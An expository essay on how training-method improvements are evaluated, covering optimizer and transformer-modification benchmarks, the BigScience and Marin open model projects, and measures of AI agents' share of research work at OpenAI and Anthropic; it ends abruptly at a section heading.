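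Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that several papers had taken their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe, with a learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. The papers that introduced the optimizers Mars and Cautious AdamW both used this recipe, and both claimed a twofold speedup.

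Chance can also inflate a reported improvement. If a researcher tries ten settings that make no difference and reports the best run, that run will beat an average one by about 1.5 standard deviations.

### Donoho's argument about shared research

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that machine learning moves fast because its researchers share data, share code that others can run, and compete openly on the same tasks. He calls the result frictionless reproducibility, which lets people build on each other's work almost immediately. He thinks the past decade was when these practices matured, and that it is premature to call it the decade in which AI was achieved.

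This is a strong version of the case for coordination, but the field also gained an enormous amount of compute in the same decade, so the speed of its progress can't show which mattered more. Research on optimizers is a slightly better test, because it had public data and code for years but no agreed way to compare results. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) concludes that progress on training methods had stalled because this was missing. The researchers who reached that conclusion had just spent years building such a comparison, so they had a stake in it.

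### Fifty-one variants of the transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models contained few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues, a group mostly from Google, rebuilt many of these changes in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They compared each change with a lightly updated transformer of 223 million weights. In most cases they kept either the number of weights or the number of calculations about the same, and they used the same training settings for nearly all the variants. They trained each model on about 34 billion tokens, then on tasks such as summarising articles and answering questions. They also trained every variant separately to translate English into German.

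Of the 51 variants reported, 15 had a lower final loss than the baseline. Five of these improved on it by 0.011 or less, while the baseline's loss early in training varied by about 0.005 between repeated runs.

Narang and colleagues noticed that the successful changes were mostly small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. Some examples:

| Variant | Final loss | Difference from the baseline |
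|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer | 1.789 | about the same speed |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | 1.821 | 5% faster |
| Mixture of softmaxes, a more complex last step | 1.821 | 36% slower |
| Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design | 1.758 | five times as many weights, same codebase |
| Synthesizer, with partly fixed attention patterns | 1.828 | 31% more weights, same codebase |

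SwiGLU and RMSNorm later became standard, and both are among the components Gundlach and colleagues tested. The common test therefore identified some details that mattered, but only a few.

The link with the codebase is harder to explain, since a good idea shouldn't depend on which program its inventor used. Narang and colleagues checked whether they had made mistakes in rebuilding the methods by contacting the developers of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct. They concluded that improvements often depend on details of the surrounding program and don't carry over to another. If so, two laboratories with different code can each collect improvements that don't work in the other's.

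Another possible explanation is that the shared settings suited the baseline better than the proposed improvements. Narang and colleagues replied that a useful improvement should work without special settings, and that if settings were decisive, some methods would have happened to suit the shared ones. They also tried 25 new configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, which passes text through the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt. The loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182 at that stage of training. The successful configurations cut the number of repetitions from 16 to two, which nearly abandons the idea of repeating a layer. One method's failure is weak evidence about the others, though, and trying 25 configurations of each would have taken 25 times as much compute.

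### A newer list and a larger model

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with more recent ideas and a model of 1.2 billion weights. Their count of 20 methods includes the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19 changes. They ranked models by average accuracy on 12 sets of questions instead of by loss. To measure how much results vary by chance, they trained the baseline three times and found a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.2 percentage points.

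Six changes appeared to help, seven made no clear difference and six did harm. But with 19 comparisons, one useless change would typically pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5% threshold by 19, and only two changes met the stricter standard. Softpick, which makes attention ignore tokens of below-average relevance, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the rescaling steps, gained 0.7.

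In a model with 3 billion weights, training with HybridNorm then broke down within 3,500 steps in all three attempts. Softpick's result isn't secure either. Comparing its three runs directly with the baseline's three gives a probability of about 0.5% that the difference is luck, about twice the strict limit of 0.26%. The ranking of the promising changes at 3 billion weights also had little relation to their ranking at 1.2 billion. The best one in the larger model was a combination that had shown no clear benefit in the smaller one.

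Validation loss was a poor measure of some failures. Replacing the usual attention formula with a simpler one, sigmoid attention, raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Such a change could look almost harmless in a contest that ranks entries by loss alone.

Like Narang's group, Zhao and colleagues didn't tune each method separately. In their test, a recent design from Moonshot's Kimi team lost six points, although the team had reported a gain. The design may depend on something in Moonshot's code, or it may only need a different learning rate. A fair number of good ideas could fail only because their settings weren't tuned, so this kind of test can underrate a method, whereas a weak baseline makes it look better than it is.

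### AlgoPerf

The AlgoPerf competition deals with both errors by fixing in advance how much tuning every method gets. A working group of MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, developed the rules over several years. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams.

Entrants had to train eight networks to a set level of performance on tasks such as image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Every scored run used the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia V100 chips. Entrants could change the optimizer and its schedules, the selection of training examples and the number of examples per step. They couldn't change the networks or speed up other parts of the program.

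In one category, each team submitted a range for every setting, and the same ranges applied to all eight tasks. The organisers drew five combinations from these ranges and used the time of the fastest. They repeated this five times and took the median, so that one lucky draw couldn't decide the result. In the other category, teams got no separate tuning runs, and any time their method spent trying settings counted as training time. The baselines followed the same rules as the submissions.

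| | With five tuning trials | Without separate tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
| Average speedup over the baseline | about 28% | about 8% |
| Submissions that beat the baseline | 5 | 1 |

Shampoo is an optimizer from 2018 that tracks how the rows and columns of each weight matrix have been changing and uses this to rescale the next update. It won because it worked fairly well on almost all of the eight tasks, though it was the fastest on only two and took more than twice as long as the best submission on translation. No submission reached the target on all eight tasks, and only one reached it reliably on ResNet, a well-studied image network.

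The organisers also checked for methods that fit one task too closely. They made small changes to most of the networks, such as using a different activation function. A submission that failed on the changed version, or took too long, lost its score on the original as well. In the category with tuning, six submissions and the baseline each lost their score on one task under this rule. Shampoo kept all of its scores. Nobody can tell how many records from a single-task contest, such as the speedrun, would pass a similar check.

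### Retuning AdamW and its rivals

Five trials are enough for a fair comparison but may not show each optimizer's best performance. Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers much more thoroughly, and published their code and runs through Marin, an open project that trains language models.

They changed one setting at a time, tried each value on a list, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They continued until no single change helped. In one sweep for AdamW, a longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. They did this for models of 130 to 520 million weights, using one to eight times as much text as Chinchilla scaling recommends.

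A full search for every optimizer's best settings at 1.2 billion weights would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted them with a fitted formula for how the best settings change with model size and the amount of training text. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, and the loss with the predicted settings was within 0.003 of the loss with the settings the search found.

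They measured speedup by the amount of text an optimizer saves. For each model size, they fitted AdamW's loss with the curve

L(D) = α × D^(−B) + β

where D is the number of training tokens and α, B and β are fitted constants. If a rival reaches a certain loss with 10 billion tokens, and the curve says that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Models up to 520 million weights | 1.2 billion weights |
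|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |

No optimizer exceeded 1.4 at any of the smaller sizes. Soap's claim came closest to the measured result, and its developers were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately. This supports the view that weak baselines caused most of the exaggeration. Sophia's developers did find the best learning rate for AdamW in their program, but the program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made that rate much lower than it would otherwise have been.

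The decline with size matters most for companies that train large models. At 1.2 billion weights, the 1.1-fold speedup no longer improved results on standard question sets, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with the usual amount of training text.

That prediction goes well beyond the experiments, and there is other evidence against it. Jordan's model with 1.5 billion weights matched the largest GPT-2 in 10 hours with Muon but needed 13.3 with AdamW. Moonshot and Z.ai, which used Muon in much larger models, also had good reason to check first that it was worth using. In the smaller models, Muon's advantage also grew with the amount of training text, so it doesn't depend on model size alone.

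A second careful benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, produced a different ranking, with Mars ahead of Muon. Wen's group traced most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and Mars is designed to reduce that noise. The two groups had different hardware, which made different batch sizes practical. The best method in a common test may therefore not be the best for people working under other conditions.

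### Muon and Shampoo on the optimizer track

In May 2026 a dispute over Muon and Shampoo led to a similar round of retuning on the speedrun's optimizer track, but this time in public and by people who favoured different methods. The two optimizers are close relatives. If G is the gradient of a layer, Shampoo changes the weights by

L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

where L adds up G × Gᵀ over many steps and R adds up Gᵀ × G. Suppose Shampoo forgot all earlier steps. With the decomposition G = U × S × Vᵀ, L would be U × S² × Uᵀ and R would be V × S² × Vᵀ, so the update becomes

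U × S^(−1/2) × S × S^(−1/2) × Vᵀ = U × Vᵀ

This is Muon's update, apart from the averaging of recent gradients. The main difference is how much information each method keeps from earlier steps, and poor settings for either one could easily hide whether keeping more helps.

Settings could change whether a new optimizer looked better than Muon. *Leaderboard*, one participant's log of results on this track, lists two Muon baselines from Jordan's repository, both dated 26 April, one needing 3,600 steps and the other 3,500. The listed differences are a learning rate of 0.025 in place of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.0125 in place of 0.01. During the dispute, as rivals tuned each other's methods, the number of steps the Muon baseline needed fell further, from 3,375 to 3,250. A new optimizer that needed 3,250 steps would have looked 11% faster than the slower April baseline, but no faster than the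 retuned one.

Inventors have little reason to spend weeks improving the method they hope to beat, but in a public contest someone else usually wants to. Participants could also reuse what their rivals had learned. For example, one posted result combined the learning rate from one person's entry for NorMuon, a variant of Muon, with an adjustment from another person's NorMuon entry.

However, the track counts steps and ignores how long each one takes, which favours Shampoo. Modoranu, Zmushko and colleagues, who are developing a faster version, describe Shampoo in *DASH* as significantly slower to run because of its heavy internal calculations. Shampoo still won on AlgoPerf, which measured time, so its slower steps don't always cancel the benefit. But a lead of a few percent in steps is weak evidence of which optimizer would finish first.

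### Competitive records as evidence

Jordan had proposed this kind of contest as a general standard of evidence when he introduced Muon. He pointed out that researchers had claimed large gains over AdamW for many published optimizers, yet hardly anyone used them. Companies spend billions of dollars on training and would welcome a cheaper method, so he concluded that the research was at fault, most often because of poorly tuned baselines. Other researchers then waste time and money trying to build on the results. He therefore wants researchers, whenever possible, to show that a new training method works by using it to set a record in a popular contest.

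Jordan gives two reasons to trust such records. The baseline is the previous record, which many people have already tried to improve. And if a new method wins only because the old one was badly tuned, someone can take the record by restoring the old one and tuning it properly. He argued that readers therefore only had to believe that some competent person wanted the record. For example, Muon takes longer per step than AdamW, so anyone who could make AdamW learn as much per step would set a new record by switching back to it. When Jordan wrote this, Muon had stayed in the script through 12 further records by seven researchers.

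Muon's history supports the proposal. The record that introduced it was faster by a factor of 1.26, close to the 1.3 that Wen and colleagues later measured in small models. Published work had claimed a factor of two. But the argument about removing a slow method works only when methods are judged by running time. On the optimizer track, where extra calculation per step isn't counted, AdamW's speed would give it no advantage.

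More seriously, a record on one small task may not mean much elsewhere. Muon's lead shrank in Wen's larger models, and HybridNorm failed at 3 billion weights. A single contest also fixes how long models train. Wen's group found that Muon did best with moderate amounts of text but fell behind Soap when the models trained for much longer. Muon would keep winning a contest with short runs even if Soap were better for a company that trains its models on far more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends.

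Contests with many tasks reduce this problem but take a lot of compute to run. AlgoPerf's organisers needed about 49,000 hours on eight-chip machines, or more than five years on a single machine. Even tuning for one small task can take a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's AI agents made about 10,000 runs on the optimizer track and used 14,000 H200 hours to lower the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. If only people with spare chips can tune thoroughly, contest results partly reflect access to chips.

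A common test can also narrow what people try. AlgoPerf rules out changes to the networks, and Zhao and colleagues left out architectures other than transformers. An optimizer that works best with an unusual architecture would do badly in AlgoPerf, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison would exclude that architecture altogether. These restrictions make results comparable, but researchers who want recognition will tend to work on whatever the test can measure. Jordan's standard would be safer as one kind of evidence among several, with a second test at a larger size before anyone relies on the result.

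### How much the surviving details are worth

Common tests can avoid a lot of duplicated work. Suppose five laboratories want to know which of Narang's 51 variants help. If each tests all of them, they need 255 experiments. If one laboratory tests them all and publishes its results, and the other four check only the 15 promising variants in their own code, they need 111. The four laboratories have to run these checks because improvements often fail to transfer between codebases, so sharing results saves more work when laboratories also share code.

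But among the methods that work, the choice often matters less than their inventors thought. Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Kron, use different update rules, yet they reached similar losses in long runs. Muon makes each update equally strong in all directions, which had seemed to be the point of the method. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, 2026) claims that making these strengths random or inverting them works just as well. In Wen's experiments, finding the right learning rate for AdamW sped up training by up to a factor of two, more than any new optimizer did.

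Small gains can still be valuable to a company with a large training budget. A 1.1x speedup cuts the cost of a run by 9%, which would have saved about $35 million of the estimated $390 million cost of training GPT-4.5. Even at the H100 rental price quoted earlier, scoring the whole AlgoPerf contest would have cost less than $1.4 million, so a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for why the field went years without such a test. It is much less certain that the 9% saving would hold in a run as large as GPT-4.5's, and finding out would take far more compute than any of these contests used.

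## Open collaborations that train whole models

A project that trains a complete large model has to find out whether its methods work at that scale, which small contests can't show. It also has to collect the text, write the software, keep hundreds of chips busy and finish before its access to them ends. More than a thousand volunteers signed up for BigScience, an open project that produced a language model called BLOOM in 2021 and 2022. Marin, another open project, started at Stanford University in 2024 and published the optimizer study by Wen and colleagues. It has grown to only ten full-time staff, but it documents its experiments in public as they happen.

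### BigScience and its volunteers

*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces the project of the same name to conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with close to 2,700 GPUs. They soon agreed to train a language model with about 100 billion weights. Companies were training most models of that size in private, without oversight from other researchers. The project applied for a large grant of computing time and promised openness, inclusion and responsibility.

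The collaboration that trained BLOOM grew from ten proposed working groups to 30, on subjects that included data, architecture, engineering, evaluation and law. The groups decided by consensus, answering the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise before moving on. More than 1,200 people registered, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper describing the model. Akiki and colleagues mapped 308 participants with at least one traceable contribution, about a quarter of those registered. Some participants worked on research never meant to feed into the model, so the number registered greatly overstates the labour behind BLOOM.

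The participants' complaints are mostly about time. Akiki and colleagues explain that BigScience should have settled its rules for handling data before looking for sources, and found the sources before preparing and analysing the text. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so the groups had to do much of this in parallel, with mixed success. Compute therefore limited the project through its timing as well as its quantity. The groups preferred written discussion because it let people in every time zone take part, but they needed live meetings for anything subtle, and those were hard to arrange across all continents.

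### How the volunteers designed BLOOM

The grant for the final model was one million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the architecture group decided how to use them. The group tested versions of a standard transformer with 1.3 billion weights rather than looking for a new architecture. It trained most versions on 112 billion tokens and measured average accuracy on 27 sets of questions, where guessing would score 33.3%. By the 6 × N × D formula, each 112-billion-token run took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or very roughly 2,000 chip-hours.

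| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ALiBi in place of a learned encoding of word order | 41.71 | 43.70 |
| Rotary encoding in place of a learned one | 41.71 | 41.46 |
| No encoding of word order | 41.71 | 41.23 |
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU | 42.79 | 42.95 |
| An extra rescaling step after the input layer | 43.46 | 42.24 |
| Text in 13 languages in place of English only | 41.72 | 38.55 |

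ALiBi, the clear winner, weakens the attention between two tokens as the distance between them grows. One of its inventors, Ofir Press, belonged to the group that ran the test. Narang and colleagues had found that changes tend to succeed when people who know the code implement them, though this doesn't make the result wrong. Rotary encoding did slightly worse than the older method here, but Gundlach and colleagues later measured a gain of 1.44 from it, using a different baseline and a different test. One group's careful ablation evidently doesn't settle such a detail for everyone else.

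The group also made a mistake with SwiGLU. It kept GeLU for BLOOM because SwiGLU seemed slower, but later found that most of the slowdown came from a layer width of 5,456, which didn't divide evenly among the GPU's parallel units. A different width would have avoided the problem, and Le Scao and colleagues recommended SwiGLU for future models. The loss of 0.16 points hardly mattered, but a team with more experience of these chips might have caught the error in time.

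### BLOOM and other models of its time

The trial models compared well with other open models but poorly with OpenAI's. A trial model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on a well-known English text collection, scored 43.46%, slightly above the 42.94% of GPT-Neo, an earlier open model of the same size. OpenAI's Babbage, which the group believed to be equally large, scored 45.30%. A trial model with 13 billion weights scored 47.09%, below the 49.28% of an OpenAI model that was probably about half its size. Le Scao and colleagues blamed the low quality of the English text in the multilingual collection they had used.

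The project did better in other languages. Its 1.3-billion-weight multilingual model averaged 44.5% on a test of logical inference in eight languages, level with XGLM, an existing multilingual model that was slightly larger and had trained on more than four times as much text. BLOOM's low English scores are partly the result of a deliberate choice to spread its training over many languages.

BLOOM was also too large for its compute budget. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, and large runs typically achieve a third to a half of that, so a million GPU-hours provide roughly 4 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. For a model with 176 billion weights, that is enough to train on only two or three tokens per weight. Under Chinchilla scaling, the ratio should be about 20, which would have required a model about a third of the size and about three times as much text. Le Scao and colleagues had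 planned the size using a fit that agreed with OpenAI's 2020 rule. DeepMind's correction in 2022 probably came too late for a project with a fixed slot on a supercomputer, and discussion among the volunteers could hardly have exposed the error sooner.

### Marin's public record

Marin has a much smaller team and records its work more strictly. The team opens an issue for every experiment, a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub where anyone can comment. Entries in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link these pages to the training logs and, where there is one, to a short conclusion. Before its big runs, the team also publishes a forecast of the final loss, and it streams the training log live. Failed experiments therefore stay on record, unlike in the speedrun.

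An open record of experiments lets anyone read why a safeguard is still needed. Late in training an 8-billion-weight model, the scores from which the network calculates its predictions grew out of control. The team found that z-loss, a small penalty on large scores, prevented this, and used it throughout its next big run. In 2026 the team tried leaving z-loss out because a newer optimizer already restrained the last layer's weights. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the training loss then blew up in long runs, so the team kept the penalty.

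Marin got its first chips from Google, whose TPU Research Cloud lends them to researchers. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) recalls that he and Percy Liang set out to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a popular open-weight model, with a model whose code and data were public as well as its weights. Marin 8B matched or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) gives 14 of 19, possibly because it leaves out ties.

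### A training run that nearly failed

The next model had 32 billion weights, and for most of the summer of 2025 a single full-time engineer looked after it. The team mostly scaled up the recipe that had worked for the smaller model. The loss soon showed more spikes than before, though the model recovered after each one. Outsiders could follow the run in the public log, and Marin recalls in its retrospective that some said the run was doomed and others said the spikes looked acceptable.

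The team first limited the size of the training steps. It lowered the cap on the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2, then clipped unusually large updates, and then, at the suggestion of a researcher outside the project, skipped them. These changes made the spikes less severe but didn't stop them, and after 80,000 steps they became unavoidable. The team then rebuilt the optimizer's record of past updates, which helped for a few thousand steps. It also tried the Muon optimizer without retuning the whole schedule, but the loss eventually began to climb.

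The team stopped the loss spikes by adding QK-Norm to the attention step. In this step, a transformer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's list of numbers, the query, with the other's, the key. If these numbers grow too large, the scores become extreme and training can become unstable. QK-Norm rescales both lists before the multiplication. The team copied the existing weights into an otherwise identical network with QK-Norm and continued from step 80,000. The loss jumped and never spiked again after recovering within about 10 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 2.7 trillion the model had already processed.

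The team could have used this fix from the start. Researchers at DeepMind and at OLMo, another open project, had already reported that QK-Norm prevents such spikes. Marin's engineers had considered it and decided against it, out of what they call "some hubris" after the smaller model had trained smoothly without it. They had access to the shared knowledge, but someone still had to judge which of many published warnings applied to this run. The answer wasn't obvious, because the public comments were too contradictory to help much and Meta had apparently trained larger Llama models without QK-Norm.

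The final phase, in which the learning rate falls and better text is added, also went wrong the first time. The training text accidentally included test questions from a set of school mathematics problems in a nonstandard format, and the model scored about 22 points below the weakest competing model on the standard version. Poor shuffling had also placed related documents close together. The team repeated the phase with cleaner data and a better shuffle. The discarded attempt had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, or roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a third to a half of the compute used to train BLOOM.

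| Model | Average of 19 tests | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B, first attempt | 63.0 | 54.7 | 10.4 |
| Marin 32B, final | 65.2 | 69.1 | 15.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B, also fully open | 63.2 | 76.4 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 65.1 | 82.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 68.1 | 89.3 | 36.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 (Nvidia) | 68.6 | 84.1 | 68.3 |

Marin ran its own tests of models before post-training. The final version of its model beat the best earlier model with public code and data, and roughly equalled Google's model. It was far behind in mathematics, even compared with an Nvidia model that had fewer than half as many weights. OLMo 3, which a much larger team released a month later, tied with Marin's model on a wider set of tests but did better in mathematics and programming.

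### From one employee to ten

Hall writes that Marin had by then done nearly everything one full-time person could do with borrowed infrastructure and whatever chips were available. The project joined Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to bring frontier AI to universities, and within a year had ten full-time staff. They built software that schedules jobs on chips around the world, a system for preparing text, and a series of small models for predicting how larger ones will perform.

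In its next two big runs, the project trained mixture-of-experts models, named for their total and active weights. The first, 129B-A16B, needed 6.7 times less compute than the team's earlier recipe, but the speedup on the TPUs it used was only 3.6 times. The second, 67B-A2B, is nicknamed Snowball. Both finished within 1% of their target loss, with no loss spikes.

Snowball is the best evidence that Marin's methods improved. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball, before post-training, beat Marin 32B with a tenth of the training compute on the tests the team had chosen for the older model. Better procedure can't account for all of this tenfold reduction. Snowball used mixture-of-experts layers, which were already well known, and the estimates quoted earlier put their gain between a factor of 2 and a factor of 20. The training text had also changed, and the team had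 ten times as many people.

In Marin's own tests, the finished Snowball performs about as well as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which was released more than a year earlier. Feuer estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He also calls it the first Marin release with substantial contributions from people outside Stanford and Open Athena. So for two years, Marin had been open mainly in that anyone could read its work, while a small group did nearly all of it. That group has been a paid staff since joining Open Athena.

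The largest model so far, 535B-A23B, finished its main training on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift from the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori for the chips. The team had published a prediction of the model's performance on a standard collection of texts, based on runs 300 times smaller.

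A fixed supply of 768 GB200 chips and a December deadline shaped the design. Dial, who led the work on architecture, planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. Each week the team asked whether another week of tuning the software would improve the model more than starting at once. The team also stayed close to the architecture of the two earlier runs, because the evidence that they were stable would not have applied to a very different design.

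Dial used the month before launch to look for problems nobody had thought of. In one test, the team applied a new optimizer to the table that turns tokens into numbers. At the planned learning rate everything looked fine, and the largest gradient spike was about six times the typical value. When the team raised the table's learning rate by 20%, the largest spike was 60 times the typical value, and at 40% it was 700 times. The team went back to a simpler optimizer for the table. In another case, a faulty calculation had made the last layer's weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten. A team with too few chips for long trial runs could easily have missed this fault.

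### The compute gap

The formula 6 × N × D gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Marin 32B and 2.5 × 10^24 for the new model, counting only active weights. The frontier figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Open model | Year of training | Training compute (FLOP) | Frontier model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 4 to 6 × 10^23 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | about 40 to 60 |
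| Marin 32B | 2025 | 1.2 × 10^24 | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | about 50 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | GPT-5, a year earlier | about 27 |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 but released it in March 2023. The ratio for 2026 is probably too low, because it compares a new open model with a frontier model from the year before. Marin's latest run also used less than half the compute that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, so Marin is well behind even the Chinese companies that publish their weights.

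The gap in compute for experiments is likely to be much larger. One GB200 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so Marin's 768 GB200s equal about 1,900 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, around 900 times as many. This comparison is rough, because much of OpenAI's supply serves users and Marin also has TPUs. But Marin had to use its chips for tests before the final run, while a frontier laboratory can do both at once.

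Marin couldn't use the full speed of its chips either. Its 768 chips, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, could have done 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 80 days, about five times what the model needed by the simple formula. No large run gets close to peak speed, but many reach more than a fifth of it. With more engineers or more weeks, Marin could probably have trained a larger model using the same donated compute.

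### Compute, direction and procedure

BigScience had far more people than Marin, yet it could not test most of its choices at a useful size, and it planned its model with a rule that only a company with much more compute could correct. This is good evidence that volunteers and open code don't make up for a lack of chips, but weaker evidence that the project lacked experienced direction. The architecture group included well-known researchers, though few people anywhere had trained a model that large in 2021, and Akiki and colleagues note that the groups had little existing work to rely on at that scale. Reaching consensus among 30 groups surely took time, but nobody ran the same project under a single leader for comparison.

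Marin makes individuals responsible for specific parts of the project. Dial led the architecture and training recipe, for example, and Will Held handled much of the data and evaluation. The work went ahead while Hall was ill or on holiday in the weeks before the 2026 launch, which he says would have been impossible when he was the only full-time employee. Better procedure helped, but Marin was also paying nine more people by then.

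At a fixed budget, avoided waste is the saving easiest to attribute to procedure. Repeating the last phase of Marin 32B added about 17% to the cost of the run, and the later runs had no comparable failure. Even if good records and forecasts halved the cost of every run, a fiftyfold gap in compute would shrink only to twenty-five-fold. Good records and forecasts would be worth more if they prevented a run from failing completely, because a project with one chance a year on donated chips can't simply start again.

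Comparing BigScience and Marin can't isolate any one of these causes. Marin began three years later and could borrow QK-Norm, Muon, Chinchilla scaling and tested mixture-of-experts designs, several of them from companies. It also aimed mainly at a strong model, while BigScience wanted to include more languages and more kinds of people. Comparing Marin 32B with Snowball is more controlled because the project and many of its practices stayed the same, but its staff, data and architecture all changed within a year. Other researchers could use Marin's public logs to retrain the older recipe on the newer text, which would at least separate the effect of the data from that of the other changes.

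## AI agents as additional researchers

Marin took about a year to grow from one full-time employee to ten. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's research division added labour much faster by adding AI agents instead of people. These are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running an experiment. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its human researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. If labour limits research, such an increase should make progress much faster.

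### How much work agents do at the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) converts the agents' running time into eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, the research division used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures time, not results, so a day an agent spends on a useless idea counts as much as a day that produces an improvement. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

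The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The junior researcher's salary quoted earlier, $350,000 a year, is about $1,400 per working day, so the heaviest users' agents would cost an outside customer several times as much as a junior researcher.

OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

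Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared programs in May 2026. In September, the company added an index of how much of its research and development Claude leads (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

| Laboratory | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
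| OpenAI | agent-workdays per human workday, August 2026 | 3.1 | counts time, not results |
| OpenAI | successful tasks of 4 to 8 human hours that needed human intervention | over half | an AI classifier judged success |
| Anthropic | share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% | lines of code differ greatly in importance |
| Anthropic | merged code per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times as much | more code isn't always better |
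| Anthropic | share of research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

The last figure was below 1% in February. But each task counts as either led by Claude or not, so a moderate improvement in the model can move many tasks into the first category at once. Humans also still supervised the work.

### From more code to faster research

An eightfold increase in code doesn't make research eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole process when one part of it becomes faster:

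speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time that the part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If coding took half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the researcher works 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company described as a case of Amdahl's law.

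Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model.

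Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects, though with older tools. METR (2026) reports that open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI in early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. Still, developers' own estimates were unreliable in the earlier study, so the twelvefold figure is little evidence of how much research labour Anthropic has gained.

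### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

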